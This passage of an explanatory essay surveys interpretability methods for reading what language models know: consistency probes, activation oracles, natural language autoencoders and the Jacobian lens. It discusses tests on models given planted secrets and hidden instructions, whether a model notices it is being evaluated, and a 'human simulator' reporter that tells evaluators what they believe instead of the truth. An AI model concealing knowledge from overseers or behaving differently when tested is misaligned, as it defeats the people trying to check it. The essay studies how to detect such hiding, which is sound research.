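In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues tried to find what a language model knows without using any labels. They relied on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. They turned each question into two texts, one answered "yes" and the other "no", and recorded the model's activations for both. They then trained a linear probe that gives the two texts the probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, by minimising

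(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first part of the loss is zero if the probabilities add up to 1. The second part penalises the probe for giving 0.5 to everything, which would add 0.25 to the loss. Before training, they subtracted the average activation for each ending so that the probe couldn't succeed just by detecting the word "yes".

Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probe was on average about four percentage points more accurate than asking the model directly. It also remained accurate when the prompt encouraged the model to give wrong answers. Many people therefore hoped that the method had found a "truth direction" in the activations.

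In 2023 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed that many other features meet the same conditions. They added either "banana" or "shed" at random to the end of each question. A probe could give "yes" a probability of 1 and "no" a probability of 0 if the question ends in "banana", and do the reverse if it ends in "shed". Its two probabilities would always add up to 1 and leave no uncertainty, so its loss would be zero, even though its output doesn't depend on which answer is true. The method often found the random word instead of the answer. When the text mentioned the opinion of a character called Alice, the method often found that instead.

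The result with Alice is more worrying for the vault. A person's beliefs would also be consistent, because people rarely believe both a statement and its negation. A search based on consistency could therefore find the human simulator's answer as easily as the true one.

### Training a model to describe activations

More recent methods produce sentences instead of directions. In 2024 Alexander Pan and colleagues introduced LatentQA, in which a language model answers questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such models on about a million examples of several kinds. An activation oracle starts as a copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens, such as "?". At each placeholder, the researchers add an activation v from the original model to the oracle's own early activation h, after scaling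 v to the same length:

h′ = h + |h| · v/|v|

In training, the oracle answered questions about the instructions that the original model had received, classified texts, and predicted the words before or after the text that the activations came from. The researchers then tested it on models in which other people or they themselves had planted knowledge:

| Planted knowledge | Accuracy of the oracle | Comparison |
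|---|---|---|
| A secret word that the model hints at but never states | 21% | 4% for the best other interpretability method |
| A hidden instruction that the model follows | 59% | 52% for the best other interpretability method |
| Invented facts about fictional people, open models | About 14% | About 5% for an untrained copy |

An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35% on invented facts, although extra types of training data made no clear difference there. On one of three tests with secrets, a method that didn't look inside the model did better than the oracle. That method had the model continue a sentence that began with words like "The secret is".

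An oracle can also succeed by working out what text the activations came from and then answering from the text, as any reader could. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that this makes oracles hard to evaluate. The test on fictional people rules this out, because the only text was "My name is" and a name. The oracle may have scored low on that test because the facts were missing from the activations at that point. The models that had learned the facts correctly answered over 80% of open questions about them but did little better than guessing when the same questions required a yes or no answer.

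Karvonen and colleagues found that their oracles often guess wrong and answer even when confidence is low. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes blind spots, where an oracle fails to report particular concepts that the activations contain. A user who doesn't already know the answer can't tell whether the oracle missed a concept or the concept is absent.

### Descriptions that rebuild the activation

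Oracles need training questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this with two language models. The verbaliser turns an activation h into a text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation ĥ. The researchers train both to make ĥ close to h and measure success by

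1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 would be perfect.

This score doesn't require the text to be true. If the verbaliser wrote "dogs" for every baking recipe and the reconstructor learned this code, the score wouldn't drop. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the same criticism, that the score compares lists of numbers, not claims. To keep the texts readable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained the verbaliser on summaries that another language model wrote of ordinary text, then penalised it for moving too far from that style. The descriptions still contain false details, though these usually fit the theme. For instance, a description of a text about a dynasty may name a king the text never mentions.

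Interventions provide better evidence. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet, the description of its activation suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching changes elsewhere in the description. They then converted both versions into activations and steered the model with the difference. About half the time, the ending of the new line matched the edit.

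The researchers could not directly check whether Claude believes it is being tested, because nobody can observe the belief, so they compared texts that should make it more or less likely. The descriptions mentioned testing more often for artificial evaluations than for real conversations, and less often when the researchers made the evaluations more realistic. The descriptions therefore track something related to the belief, but they could also be tracking how artificial the text looks.

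Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, come closer to measuring knowledge that a model can't state. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to identify a blogger's age group, the period of a book, or the native language of someone writing in English. With nearly all of 32 ways of phrasing the question, Qwen was more accurate when given the verbaliser's descriptions of its activations than when given the text itself. However, the verbaliser might have learned to infer such things during its training, in which case some of the knowledge would be the verbaliser's rather than Qwen's.

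With longer training, accuracy on the period of a book rose and then fell, even though the reconstructions kept improving. A judge that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones made the descriptions more accurate, but prolonged use made them vague. The judge could only assess claims it could verify, so the method has the same limit as the evaluator in the vault. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) extends the approach to differences between two versions of a model, and again tests it partly on concealed knowledge the researchers already know.

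### Knowledge that has no words

Some knowledge may never take a form that such descriptions can capture. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the part of a language model's activations that it is ready to put into words. They measured how a small change to an activation at one layer affects the last layer, at the same and later positions in the text, and averaged this effect over 1,000 prompts. The result is a matrix J for each layer. The Jacobian lens uses it to give every token in the vocabulary a score:

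scores = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

Here h is the activation and W is the table the model uses to turn its last activation into tokens. Norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns them into shares that add up to 1. The highest-scoring tokens are those the activation generally makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. For example, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the raw sequence of a protein, the lens showed words for the protein's biological function.

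Only a few of these word directions are strongly active at a time. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the set of activations that such small combinations can produce. Most of the model's features lie outside it. When they suppressed the J-space, the model could still write fluently but struggled with complicated reasoning. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, recalling simple facts doesn't involve the J-space either.

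So a model can use much of what it has learned without preparing to say it. Asking the model for that knowledge may not work, and the lens won't show it, though probes or sparse autoencoders might. The lens is also limited to single tokens. The paper extends it to longer phrases, and *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) offers another method for phrases, but both still rely on existing words, which are a poor fit for something like Glyph's feature I87 that may have no name. Applied to a protein model such as ESM-2, the lens would produce only amino acids, because the model has no other vocabulary.

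Even when the right word appears, it shows what the model is disposed to say, which may be false. Training on human writing favors models that represent what people would say about a protein or a vault, including their mistakes.

### Why tests with known answers aren't enough

Researchers can score these methods on planted secrets, and a method that fails to find them is unlikely to find anything harder. But in each test, someone already knew the answer, so a reporter that always gave the answer its evaluator believed would get a perfect score.

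Planted knowledge may also be easier to read. Researchers usually plant a single word or fact that people can state, and they add it to a finished model with brief extra training. A regularity that a network learned from billions of examples may be spread over many features and match no human concept. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their results come from clean, controlled settings. A score of 59%, or even 99%, on planted instructions isn't the probability that a reading of a regularity the network learned from its original training data is right.

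A harder test is possible if the people who train the reporter know less than those who score it. For example, developers could train a reporter for a medical model using only diagnoses that junior doctors made from scans, then compare its answers with biopsy results that neither the doctors nor the reporter had seen. A human simulator would repeat the doctors' mistakes, while a direct translator would correct any that the model knew were wrong. A good result would show that the reporter can correct its trainers' mistakes on questions that a biopsy can settle. People would still have to assume that it reports what the model knows on questions that no test can settle.
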